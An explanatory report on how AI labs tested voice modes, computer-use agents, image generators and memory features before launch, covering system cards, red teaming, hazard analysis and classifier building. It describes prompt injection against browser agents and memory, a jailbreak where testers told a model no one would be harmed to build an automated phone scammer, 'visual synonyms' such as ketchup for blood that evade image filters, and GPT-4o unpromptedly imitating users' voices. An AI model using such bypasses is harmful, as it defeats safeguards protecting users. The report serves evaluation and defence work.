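# How AI labs evaluated voice modes, computer-use agents, image generators and memory features at launch

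## The four product categories and what labs publish at launch

Between 2022 and 2025, AI labs added new kinds of products to the text chatbot. OpenAI released an image generator, a memory feature, a voice mode and an agent that operates a web browser. Anthropic released a model that operates a computer. The labs published something about safety at each launch. OpenAI published a long technical report on the voice mode, while for memory it published two sentences in a blog post and instructions for switching the feature off.

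Evaluators usually build tests from failures that have already harmed people. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) give the example of car crash tests. Engineers introduced dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts. Similarly, systematic errors in commercial face detection became known after companies had deployed the systems and the people they failed had reported the problem. One of those people was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition did not detect her face.

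A new kind of product has no user complaints for a lab to build tests from. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested its browser agent, Operator, against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model around its own restrictions) that it had found in real ChatGPT traffic. It had no comparable traffic for mistaken clicks and purchases, so it ran the model on 100 prompts resembling tasks it expected people to bring. The error rate might not hold for other tasks. For the voice mode, OpenAI converted existing text tests into speech with a synthesiser, and acknowledged in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) that such recordings may not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over one another.

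A lab's first release in a category can still have some relevant history. OpenAI considered the impersonation risks of its voice mode very similar to those it had already identified in Voice Engine, its speech synthesiser. Operator came out three months after Anthropic's computer-use model, so OpenAI could at least read what Anthropic had written. A category can be new to one lab when another already has a product in it, so it makes sense to define a first release as a lab's first widely available product in a category it had not offered before.

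### What each category adds to a chatbot

An image generator turns a written description into a picture. A chatbot can write a false story about a politician, but an image generator can supply what looks like a photograph of it, and people tend to treat photographs as evidence. Pictures also have to settle things that a sentence can leave open. A line of text about a veterinarian need not mention sex or skin colour; a portrait of one must show something, and OpenAI used exactly that prompt to illustrate bias in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The company's safeguards for the previous version, listed on its launch page, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, included removing the most explicit pictures from the training data, filtering prompts and uploads, and blocking photorealistic faces of real people. (A safeguard is any measure that lowers a risk: training, a filter, a confirmation step, a usage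 limit or a disabled feature.)

A voice mode lets a user talk to a model and hear it answer. Developers can build one by chaining a transcriber, a text model and a speech synthesiser, so that the model in the middle handles only text. In GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, a single neural network takes in the sound and produces the reply, in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. The input therefore carries the speaker's accent, mood and possibly identity along with the words. The output is a humanlike voice, which in principle could be anyone's. So OpenAI had to ask whether the model would identify a stranger from a recording, guess at a speaker's intelligence, or switch to an unauthorised voice. It also had to consider whether users would grow attached to the model.

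A computer-use agent carries out tasks by reading a screen or web page, clicking and typing. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude receives a screenshot, works out how many pixels across and down the cursor has to move, and clicks. Because it works from a series of screenshots, it can miss a notification that appears only briefly. The important difference from a chatbot is that an agent can cause side effects itself, such as by sending an email or placing an order. A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only when a person acts on it.

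OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by which party could harm the user or the public: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, or a website that attacks Operator. Prompt injection, the attack OpenAI had in mind, hides instructions in content that an AI system reads so that the system acts against its user's wishes. OpenAI tested Operator with cases such as an email with a title telling it to open the message immediately and text directing it to a survey. A third party can't attack a chatbot this way when the user asks a question without pasting in outside content.

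A memory feature carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. Users can ask ChatGPT to remember a fact, or it can save details without being asked. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories drawn from it. A wrong guess about the user, which would otherwise end with the conversation, can affect answers weeks later. So can a health detail or an instruction planted by someone else. Testing single conversations is therefore not enough, because the harm may appear several conversations after its cause.

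### When the labs released them

OpenAI has rewritten the DALL·E 2 launch page since it first appeared, and the page has no date at the top, so the launch date comes from other sources. Axios' *This new AI can create realistic images from your text commands* (2022), published on 7 April, places the announcement in that week. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), posted in May, confirms that the preview began in April. The Claude date comes from Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), and the change of model in Operator is documented in a system card addendum by OpenAI (2025).

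| Date | Category | What became available |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Images | OpenAI previews DALL·E 2 with a limited number of trusted users; a beta follows in July |
| October 2023 | Images | OpenAI adds DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2024 | Memory | OpenAI starts testing memory with a small portion of ChatGPT users |
| August 2024 | Voice | OpenAI publishes the GPT-4o card, which covers a limited alpha of advanced voice mode |
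| 5 September 2024 | Memory | OpenAI opens memory to free and paying users |
| 22 October 2024 | Computer use | Anthropic puts Claude's computer use into public beta |
| 23 January 2025 | Computer use | OpenAI releases Operator to a small group as a research preview |
| 11 March 2025 | Computer use | OpenAI offers the model behind Operator to selected developers |
| 10 April 2025 | Memory | OpenAI lets ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations |
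| 23 May 2025 | Computer use | OpenAI announces a newer model, based on o3, for Operator |

OpenAI began in all four categories with a limited release, which restricted either who had access or which functions were available before general availability. Anthropic went straight to a public beta aimed at developers. First access therefore often came months before ordinary users could use the product, and a lab could learn a good deal in between.

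There are too many later releases for a short table. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, including the browsers ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity Comet. Developers released 24 of the 30, or gave them major agent features, in 2024 and 2025. By early 2026 the same researchers pointed to OpenClaw agents as the newest source of concern. Labs also kept releasing image generators, and the system card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes the filters around a more recent one.

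### From model cards to system cards

A launch document is anything a lab publishes about safety when it releases a product, such as a system card, an addendum to one, a blog post or a help page. System cards contain the most evidence.

In 2018 Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a "model card" of one or two pages. The card would state who made the model, what it should and shouldn't be used for, which data the developers had tested it on, and how well it performed. They mainly wanted developers to break the results down by group, and by combinations such as age and race together, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. They wrote two sample cards, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments. The format suits a model with one job and known ways of going wrong. It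 leaves room for hazards that no one has yet thought to test only under "Ethical Considerations" and "Caveats and Recommendations".

However, companies seldom release a model alone. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta argued that a card for a single model gives an incomplete picture of a product that combines several. For example, image classifiers can help one system flag harmful posts and another decide what to recommend. Meta's first system card explained to both lay readers and experts how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Meta warned that such cards would go out of date quickly because the systems keep changing.

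OpenAI kept the name "system card" but used it differently. A footnote in its DALL·E 3 card cites both model cards and system cards as inspiration, but the card is mostly about risks: what outside testers tried, what the company measured, which filters it added and what still went wrong. In this sense, a system card is a lab's report on the risks, tests and safeguards of a model or product.

Labs follow no common standard for what they publish at launch. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with safety tests, Meta publishes 22 cards that mainly explain its ranking systems, Microsoft writes "Transparency Notes" and Google prefers model cards. A document's title is therefore a poor guide to its contents. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 agents they studied, and even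 that count is slightly uncertain because a case study in the same paper reports only two.

A blog post announces a product and explains why people might want it, and covers safety in whatever space is left. A help page tells users where the settings are. Either can contain a real finding, but labs aren't expected to describe their tests in them, and most of the memory post is about features and controls. An addendum falls somewhere between these and a full system card. When OpenAI changed the model in Operator, it referred readers to the original card for the general approach to safety, so anyone judging the later version needs both documents. Labs write all of these documents themselves, including the system cards, and choose what to include.

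### Hazards, incidents and red teaming

A hazard is a possible source of harm, while an incident is an event in which harm or a near miss occurred. The distinction matters when reading incident records. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has an entry on DALL·E 2 that includes OpenAI's document on the system's risks. In it, OpenAI warns that people could use such models to make deceptive content. This warning describes a hazard, and counting it as an incident would penalise a lab for documenting a risk.

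Developers usually look for hazards before incidents occur through red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm so that developers can fix the faults. With GPT-3, an earlier text model, OpenAI let outside scholars probe for bias while selected companies were already using it commercially. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, conceded in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database that "maybe that should change for future models", and the article's author saw the approach to DALL·E 2 as a step in that direction. OpenAI described its red teaming of DALL·E 3 as an exploration of capabilities and said it was not a comprehensive assessment of the risks.

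### Measured, named or omitted

A launch document may give a test result for a hazard, mention the hazard without a result, or omit it. Launch documents have treated prompt injection in all three ways.

OpenAI's system card for Operator reports an attack success rate of 23% over 31 scenarios for the finished model. This rate is the share of attempted attacks in a test that make the system do what the attacker wants. The measurement is limited because older versions of the model had at some point been susceptible to those same 31 scenarios, so the test drew on OpenAI's own short record of successful attacks.

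Anthropic's post on computer use defined prompt injection, acknowledged that Claude might encounter it in screenshots from internet-connected computers, and told users to take precautions, but gave no rate. Anthropic also published a *Model Card Addendum* for the same release. Its passage on prompt injection, as copied out by the software developer Willison (2024), mentions internal test sets and recommends a dedicated virtual machine, but also gives no rate. An independent record, AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, lists the addendum's conclusion that the model belonged at AI Safety Level 2 as the developer's safety evaluation. That is the tier for which Anthropic's existing precautions sufficed. A lab can therefore test for a hazard but publicly do no more than name it. Because the scale grades what a lab disclosed, it is at best a rough guide to what the lab knew.

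OpenAI's February 2024 post on memory has two sentences on privacy and safety, which cover bias and sensitive information such as health details. The post doesn't mention the risk that hidden instructions could be saved to a user's memories.

Some cases are borderline. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI discussed emotional reliance on the voice mode and quoted a tester telling the model, "This is our last day together." The remark is revealing, but the card gives no figure for how often such attachment forms or how long it lasts, so this report counts emotional reliance as named.

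Before concluding that a lab missed a hazard, a reader has to check the launch document, because hazards look obvious after an incident and it is easy to assume the lab never considered them. The check requires the original version, since labs edit these pages. The memory post now opens with three later updates above the original text, and the Operator card gained a section on developer access seven weeks after publication. A reader who mistakes the current page for the launch text may credit a lab with anticipating a hazard that it only wrote about later.

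A lab may also disclose a feature's risks in the launch document for a different product. OpenAI's February 2024 post on memory doesn't mention emotional dependence. Six months later, in the card for its voice mode, the company wrote that a system which completes tasks while "remembering" key details about a user creates a potential for over-reliance and dependence.

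## How evaluators looked for unknown hazards before launch

A lab can't measure a hazard until someone has thought of it. Before a first release, evaluators can compare the product with older ones, ask what a new capability would let people do, work through the design using hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering, or ask outside red teamers to try to break the product. OpenAI has documented all four approaches, but very unevenly. It has used outside red teamers for its major launches since DALL·E 2, while its published hazard analysis is for Codex, a model that writes code.

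### Older products and new capabilities

OpenAI has relied on comparison with earlier products most openly for image generators. In the *GPT-4o image generation system card addendum*, it credited its existing safety infrastructure and lessons from deploying DALL·E and Sora, its video generator. It still worked this way in September 2026. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) says the core safeguards rest on the same foundations as those for Images 2.0, with some additions for new risks. That makes sense for a successor, because people who tried to get around the old filters will probably try the new ones.

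Comparison with earlier products is less useful for a first release. When OpenAI compared GPT-4o's voice with Voice Engine, it could anticipate the risk that someone would upload a recording of another person and have the model speak in that voice. But the comparison gave no reason to expect the model to copy a voice without being asked, as it did in testing.

Evaluators can also start from the product's new capabilities. GPT-4o's image generator could transform photographs, and OpenAI (2025) reasoned that people could use this to alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them. The generator could also reliably put text into pictures, which OpenAI reasoned people could use to produce schematics and instructions for making weapons.

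In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's red team advises testers to decide which real-world impacts they are worried about and then work out how someone could cause them. Testers can narrow the search by considering what the system can do. For example, a small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits, won't follow malicious instructions written in it, so testing for that would waste time.

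In one case, the Microsoft testers examined whether a persuasive text model could run a phone scam. They got around the model's restrictions by telling it that no users would be harmed, and gave it a list of persuasion tactics. Then they connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech programs. This produced a working demonstration of an automated scammer, built from parts that anyone could get and that wouldn't have looked especially dangerous if tested separately.

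*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that Anthropic's pre-launch evaluations of computer use showed the tool could increase both the generation and the distribution of spam. An agent that clicks and types can post and email spam as well as write it. In response, Anthropic developed new ways to detect and stop misuse before launch, including an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. It also added protections against prompt injection.

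This is a good example of a lab finding a hazard and acting on it in time, but the public evidence is limited. Anthropic published this account ten months after the launch, without describing a test or giving the size of the effect. So outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator saw Claude send spam or only reasoned that it could.

Anthropic described some of its general methods in the same post. Its staff consider five kinds of possible harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal and harm to individual autonomy. They also ask outside specialists, for example in child safety or terrorism, to identify areas of concern, and then test the model's answers to difficult prompts in those areas. To monitor computer use after release, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and looks for patterns across an account. This method suits spam well because promotional messages look harmless individually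 but not in large numbers.

### Hazard analysis from safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have long had to look for hazards before the first accident. Since the 1940s they have used methods such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they break a system into parts and examine how each could fail. This approach became less effective as systems grew more complex and began to include software, because accidents can also result from interactions between parts that are all working as intended. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations that run it. Leveson and Thomas later turned this idea into a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

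*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes STPA in four steps and adapts it to AI. The steps might apply to a memory feature like ChatGPT's as follows. This illustration doesn't come from OpenAI.

In STPA, the analysts first list losses, which are violations of anything a stakeholder values, such as privacy or physical safety. For memory, one loss would be that a user no longer controls their private information, and another that a user acts on advice a stranger has manipulated. The analysts then draw a boundary around what the lab can control. The model, the store of memories and the settings page are inside it, while the web pages that users ask the model to read are outside. Next, they identify hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. The store might contain a statement that the user neither made nor approved, or it might keep a private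 detail that the user thinks is gone. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that each hazard can be reversed to give a constraint. For the first hazard, the constraint would be that the store must never contain a statement the user neither made nor approved.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The model controls the memory store: it can save, change or delete entries, and it gets feedback when it reads them in a later conversation. The user is above the model, because they can tell it to remember or forget something, and they can also delete entries themselves. Their feedback is whatever the product shows them about its memories. The lab is at the top. It acts through training and filters, and gets feedback from usage records and complaints. Each controller also has a "process model", a picture of the thing it controls, which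 can be wrong. For example, a user may wrongly believe that deleting a chat deletes the memories drawn from it.

In the third step, the analysts go through the arrows in the diagram and ask when each action would be unsafe. An action can be unsafe because the controller takes it, fails to take it or takes it at the wrong time.

| Controller and action | What goes wrong | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
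| Model saves a memory | It saves when it shouldn't | A web page that the user wants summarised contains an instruction to remember something | The store contains a statement the user never approved |
| Model saves a memory | It saves when it shouldn't | The user asks about a friend's illness, and the model records it as the user's own | The store contains a statement the user never made |
| User deletes a memory | The user doesn't do it | The user has deleted the chat and assumes the memory went with it | The store keeps a detail the user thinks is gone |
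| User deletes a memory | The user does it too late | The user overlooked the notice about a planted memory, which has already affected other answers | The store contained an unapproved statement for weeks |

Finally, the analysts ask how each unsafe action could happen. The model might save the sentence from the web page because it can't reliably tell the user's words from the page's. The user might not notice because the product gives too little feedback. The analysts use these scenarios to set safety requirements, such as blocking new memories while a conversation contains outside text, or asking the user to confirm them. They can also use them to design a test in which an evaluator plants an instruction in a web page, has the model summarise the page, then opens a new conversation to see whether the planted statement changes the answer.

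An analyst could have used the diagram to identify planted memories, the hazard that OpenAI omitted in February 2024, without any incident reports, but hindsight makes this look easier than it would have been. Anyone filling in that table today already knows about prompt injection, and an analyst who had never heard of it might well have left out the web page. STPA is useful because it makes people look at every connection between the parts, but they still have to imagine what could travel along it. Rismani and colleagues also point out that people agree less about what counts as a loss in AI than in aviation. Everyone considers a plane crash a loss, but some users will want a chatbot to remember their diagnosis and others will be appalled that it did.

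The method doesn't take very much work. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both STPA and FMEA to text-to-image models, with separate analyses of how training data is prepared, how the model is combined with others in a product, and how artists use it. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, after interviews with eight people who worked on such models and workshops with 15 artists. The researchers found social and ethical hazards as well as technical ones, without detailed information about the model. Several of them worked at Google Research, but they called the study illustrative, and it was not a launch evaluation. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely a hazard is, so a lab would need another way to decide which ones to test first.

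OpenAI used hazard analysis before it released an image generator. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, reports an analysis that drew on Leveson's work. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues described the procedure more fully in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). They argued that hazard analysis is difficult for machine learning because people often have a poor understanding of how such models fail, so they began by measuring what Codex could do. It could usually keep track of two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more, and it failed at code in which several processes run at once. They then assessed the probability and severity of each hazard and, in some cases, whether the harm would fall on a particular group.

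Pamela Mishkin, Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger wrote that framework with two others and also worked on OpenAI's risk document for DALL·E 2. The company therefore had people who knew how to do a hazard analysis, but the work it documented for its image generator and voice mode was mainly red teaming.

### The DALL·E 2 red team

In February 2022, about two months before it previewed DALL·E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in the model. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) describes the exercise and the risk document OpenAI published with the preview. The document used DALL·E 2's pictures for "lawyers" and "flight attendant" as examples of gender and racial bias. The model had filled in sex and race from patterns in its training data.

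OpenAI removed sexual pictures from an image generator's training data, partly because such images harm women disproportionately. The model then produced fewer pictures of women in general. Evaluators who tested only for sexual content would have judged the filter a success, so someone had to check the model's other outputs to find this side effect.

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that the red team found "visual synonyms" that got past the prompt filter's defences against sexually explicit images. A visual synonym is a harmless word for something that looks like a barred thing. For example, DALL·E 2 refused to draw a man with blood all over his shirt but drew a man with ketchup all over his shirt, according to the newsletter Year 2049's summary of OpenAI's risk document.

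An evaluator who had worked only on chatbots could easily miss visual synonyms, which are harmless words for things that look like prohibited ones. Someone reading the word "ketchup" in a story knows it isn't blood, but someone looking at a generated picture sees only a red stain. Barring the word would be a poor solution because many people have innocent reasons to use it. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against visual synonyms before deploying the system. The risk document for the preview still listed them as a way around the filters, so the company had at most reduced the problem.

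One of the testers' main suggestions was to restrict the first version to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. According to Vox, about 400 people had access at first, including employees, board members, academics and artists, and none of them could use the pictures commercially.

### GPT-4o's four phases

Two years later OpenAI ran a much larger exercise for GPT-4o. It had four phases between early March and late June 2024 and involved more than 100 outside red teamers. They spoke 45 languages between them and represented 29 countries, and their self-reported fields included linguistics, child safety, psychology, biometrics and law.

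| Phase | Testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development, with audio and text; one exchange at a time |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, which also accepted images; single and multiple exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Candidate versions with improved safeguards, which could also produce images; multiple exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates in the iPhone app's advanced voice mode, with audio and video input; live conversation |

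The phase sizes add up to 170, so some people may have tested in more than one. Testing in this order shows first what the underlying system can do without safeguards, then what the safeguards fail to stop in a nearly finished model. The drawback is that testers used an internal tool for the first three phases and had the real app, with its live spoken conversation, only in the fourth.

OpenAI asked evaluators to explore the model's capabilities, assess new risks and stress-test its safeguards, especially in speech. They noticed that the model sometimes spoke foreign languages with a non-native accent. They could get it to repeat false information and invent conspiracy theories, as was already possible with text models, but some worried that an emotional voice would make falsehoods more convincing. There was also anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the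 safeguards less reliable. Evaluators would not have found the accent and audio problems by typing to a chatbot.

On rare occasions during testing, GPT-4o stopped using its assigned voice and answered in an imitation of the user's. OpenAI had planned for people who deliberately asked the model to impersonate someone, but in these cases nobody had asked. The system card doesn't explain the cause, but the model's design suggests one. GPT-4o generates each piece of output as a continuation of everything before it, including the user's recorded voice in a spoken conversation. Because it can generate speech in a voice it has just heard, it could plausibly continue in the user's voice by mistake. A voice mode built as a chain of separate models couldn't fail in this way, because its synthesiser never receives the user's voice.

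Ahmad and colleagues use the voice imitation as their main example of a new risk that red teaming discovered. They also treat it partly as a product-quality problem, since the assistant is supposed to keep its preset voice even when no one is defrauded. OpenAI then built a classifier to detect when the assistant switched voices. The discovery is probably the best evidence in this area that open-ended testing can find risks that reasoning alone would miss.

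The other new finding was that testers spoke to the model in ways that suggested they were forming a bond with it. This happened during early testing, which included the red teaming and trials by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI published the remark about a last day together as its example. It described these cases as apparently harmless and said it would need more varied users and longer studies to define the risk.

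The observation is unusual for a red team because testers normally report what the model did, and here the evidence was what the testers themselves had said. Nobody had to break a safeguard to produce it. The idea of attachment to machines wasn't new, and the testers' areas of work already included anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a thing as a person. Later studies of users examined how common and lasting such attachment is.

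### How much red teaming can find

Red teaming is especially useful for new products. Ahmad and colleagues recommend it when no reliable benchmark exists and evaluators don't yet have enough experience with a system to know what a good benchmark would measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues reached a similar view at Microsoft after more than 80 red-teaming operations. They argue that a safety benchmark measures harms people have already defined, so it can't be relied on when a system has abilities nobody fully understands. Both teams have an interest in defending their own work, but the voice imitation example supports their view.

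Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) are much more critical of red teaming in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They compared six public cases, all involving text models or chatbots, and reviewed the research literature. They found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it, what counts as success or what the organisers should publish. In one exercise, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and neglected harder areas. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every possible risk "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer.

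Feffer and colleagues' criticism is strongest against the claim that a product is safe because a red team has tested it. An open search has no natural end and produces no list of what was left unexamined, so a lab can report 100 testers without anyone knowing what share of the hazards they found. The criticism is weaker against using red teams to discover hazards, since a single tester who hears the model reply in the tester's own voice has found a real hazard, even if the search was unsystematic. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and that their own conclusions rest on what those companies disclosed.

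Combining the methods would make sense. An STPA table gives testers a list of connections to try, so they are less likely to spend the whole exercise on the easiest attack. Testers can also find behaviour that isn't on any diagram. The GPT-4o card says OpenAI identified potential risks, explored with experts and then built measurements, so it did some analysis before testing began. However, OpenAI doesn't publish the analysis behind its initial list of risks, so readers can't check what the list left out.

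### Who tests, and for how long

The choice of testers affects what they find. Ahmad and colleagues write that for DALL·E 3, OpenAI gave priority to people with experience of bias and of misinformation in images, whereas for GPT-4 it had put more emphasis on natural science and cybersecurity. Company staff generally choose the first areas to test because they see the early results, and outsiders can then widen the search. This is practical, but if nobody at the lab has considered an area, the team may also lack a specialist to raise it.

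Red teamers' languages and backgrounds matter most when the product depends on them. A group of English speakers from one country would probably not have noticed GPT-4o's foreign accents. OpenAI later used the range of voices and accents in its diverse red team's recordings to build further tests.

Non-experts are also useful as testers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say most AI safety research assumes an attacker and overlooks ordinary users who run into harmful behaviour by accident, which they think is probably worse. Their team has played users who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot responded. They also tested an image generator by sending prompts about a secretary and a boss 50 times each, without specifying anyone's sex, and labelling the results by hand. Neither test required technical tricks, and both were closer to what happened with the testers who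 were friendly towards GPT-4o than an attempt to get around a filter would be.

Time is the harder constraint, because a tester can find a visual synonym in an hour, but finding a harm that builds up over months requires using the product for months. This is a problem for voice modes and even more so for memory features. OpenAI gives the dates of its GPT-4o red teaming phases but not the hours each person spent, so it's difficult to judge how much testing the "more than 100 red teamers" did. Results also go out of date when the lab changes the model, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI was still red teaming developers' access to GPT-4o when it published the system card in August 2024.

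Ahmad and colleagues say that outside testers strengthen trust by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. But the lab selects the testers, decides which version they see and writes the public account, which may limit their independence. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that early access can give testers an unfair advantage over competitors in their own research or business. Early access could also make testers reluctant to annoy the company that grants it, although there is no evidence in these cases that anyone held back.

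### What happens to the advice

A red team may have no authority over how the hazards it finds are handled. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. At OpenAI, staff review the findings after a campaign to see whether an existing policy covers each one. If none does, they decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues accept that testers and the company may disagree about what is safe, but they describe no procedure for settling disagreements.

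OpenAI followed the advice to limit access to DALL·E 2, but released the preview before solving the problem of stereotypes described in the risk document. Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that a small release would reveal problems that no one could predict. He also said that some researchers at the company were keen to release the model because others were catching up. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, during the preview the company began rejecting uploaded images with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and used biased images flagged by early users to evaluate a new safeguard.

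In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI responded to the testers' worry about persuasive speech by citing its persuasion tests, in which it had rated the voice mode low risk. Persuasion was already one of four risk categories in OpenAI's existing safety framework, so the card doesn't show that the testers' warning prompted those tests. Some users already had the voice mode when the company said, in the same card, that safeguards for its weakness against noise and interruptions were still at an early stage or in development.

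A lab may have good reasons to reject a tester's advice, since some suggestions will be wrong and a tester who sees only the hazard may ask for a restriction that would make the product useless. But outsiders can assess the decision only if they know about the advice. Feffer and colleagues propose that organisers state before testing how much risk they would accept, and state afterwards who is responsible for each fix and how they will be held accountable. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, likewise call for externally specified thresholds and for accountability over the risks that testers discover. The GPT-4o card does not list any recommendations that OpenAI declined, so a tester whose warning had no effect would have to make it public themselves.

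## Measured tests of image generators and voice modes

A red teamer can show that a model sometimes misbehaves, but a lab can't learn from one bad conversation how often this happens or whether a fix has worked. For that, evaluators need a test they can repeat on every new version.

### Turning a discovery into a test

According to the GPT-4o card, red teamers' data led OpenAI to create several of its quantitative tests for the voice mode. To test speaker identification, for example, evaluators first collect recordings in which someone asks the model who is speaking. If the red team has produced too few, the evaluators can generate more.

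Evaluators then write a rule for what counts as failure. If the model is asked to identify a speaker and a random person is reciting "four score and seven years ago", it should name Abraham Lincoln, because it only has to recognise the quotation. If a celebrity is saying something unremarkable, the model should refuse, because it could answer only by recognising the voice. The test has to include both kinds of request, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the second kind alone.

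OpenAI graded the answers both by hand and with a program that applied the rule. It then compared an early version of GPT-4o with the launched one. The early version correctly refused to identify speakers 83% of the time, and the launched version did so 98% of the time. On requests the model should have answered, accuracy rose from 70% to 83%, so the launched version still got about one in six wrong.

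To test the image generator built into GPT-4o, OpenAI turned thousands of conversations in which red teamers had attacked the system into an automated test, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). The test measures how often the system avoids output that breaks OpenAI's policies and how often it fulfils requests that the policies allow.

With filters on the prompts and the finished pictures, 4.5% of the results from OpenAI's image generator were unsafe, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse requests, unsafe results fell to 2.9% but wrong refusals rose to 14.4%, an increase that the safety score alone would not show.

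The extra refusals mattered much less on prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, where the system wrongly refused fewer than 1% of acceptable requests either way. Its safety score on those prompts was about 93%, lower than on the red teamers' prompts, even though the red teamers had been trying to break the system. The two sets of prompts probably covered different mixes of cases, in which case the scores aren't really comparable.

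### DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual content

A filter that checks only the prompt can't stop visual synonyms, so OpenAI also built a classifier for DALL·E 3 that checks the finished images for "racy" content, its term for possible nudity or sexual content. The classifier uses CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers describing what the image shows. OpenAI left CLIP unchanged and trained a small additional model to turn those numbers into a safety score.

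The main difficulty in training the classifier was labelling the pictures. OpenAI first ran its text moderation tool on the prompts and gave each picture its prompt's label. But a flagged prompt can still produce an innocent picture, so the classifier was trained on some wrong labels. Visual synonyms would cause the opposite error, an explicit picture labelled "safe".

Checking every picture by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI used a Microsoft service that scores each picture on how likely it is to be racy. The service also gives a yes-or-no result, but OpenAI found this unreliable for its purposes. Instead, staff ranked the pictures by score, checked a sample of 1,024 by hand, and used the results to choose the score at which they would change a label.

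The classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To train it on such cases, OpenAI took 100,000 innocent pictures and replaced a fifth of each with part of an offensive one. It also made copies with an innocent patch in the same place, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to detect the pasted rectangle and ignore what was in it.

Another cause was that the classifier processed only a square from the centre of each picture, which left out the ends of wide or tall ones. OpenAI had it process three overlapping squares and keep the score of the most suspicious one.

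OpenAI tracked progress on difficult cases with "hard64", a set of 64 offensive pictures, many with small offensive areas. The table also gives the detection rate on pictures from the alpha trial and the share of innocent pictures in a general test set that the classifier wrongly flagged. The counts out of 64 were calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Version of the classifier | Detected in hard64 | Detected in alpha set | False alarms |
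|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 64 (1.6%) | 73.5% | 22.3% |
| Original, with three squares | 2 of 64 (3.1%) | 77.6% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 of 64 (10.9%) | 83.0% | 16.9% |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's service | 24 of 64 (37.5%) | 89.8% | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 31 of 64 (48.4%) | 92.5% | 10.6% |
| Pasted patches added | 41 of 64 (64.1%) | 92.5% | 10.4% |
| Pasted patches and three squares | 50 of 64 (78.1%) | 93.9% | 10.4% |

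Cleaning the labels helped most: the classifier detected 17 more pictures and raised far fewer false alarms. Using three squares caught only one more picture at the start but nine more at the end. This makes sense, because covering the edges of a picture helps only if the classifier can recognise what is there.

The pasted patches made no difference to detection in the alpha set, so a lab without the hard set could have concluded that they weren't worth using. OpenAI also reported AUC, a broader measure of the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen offensive picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one. The original classifier had an AUC of 98.4% on one of the other test sets, but missed 63 of the 64 hard pictures. AUC and detection rate are different measures, but the contrast shows that a classifier with a good average score can still have a specific weakness.

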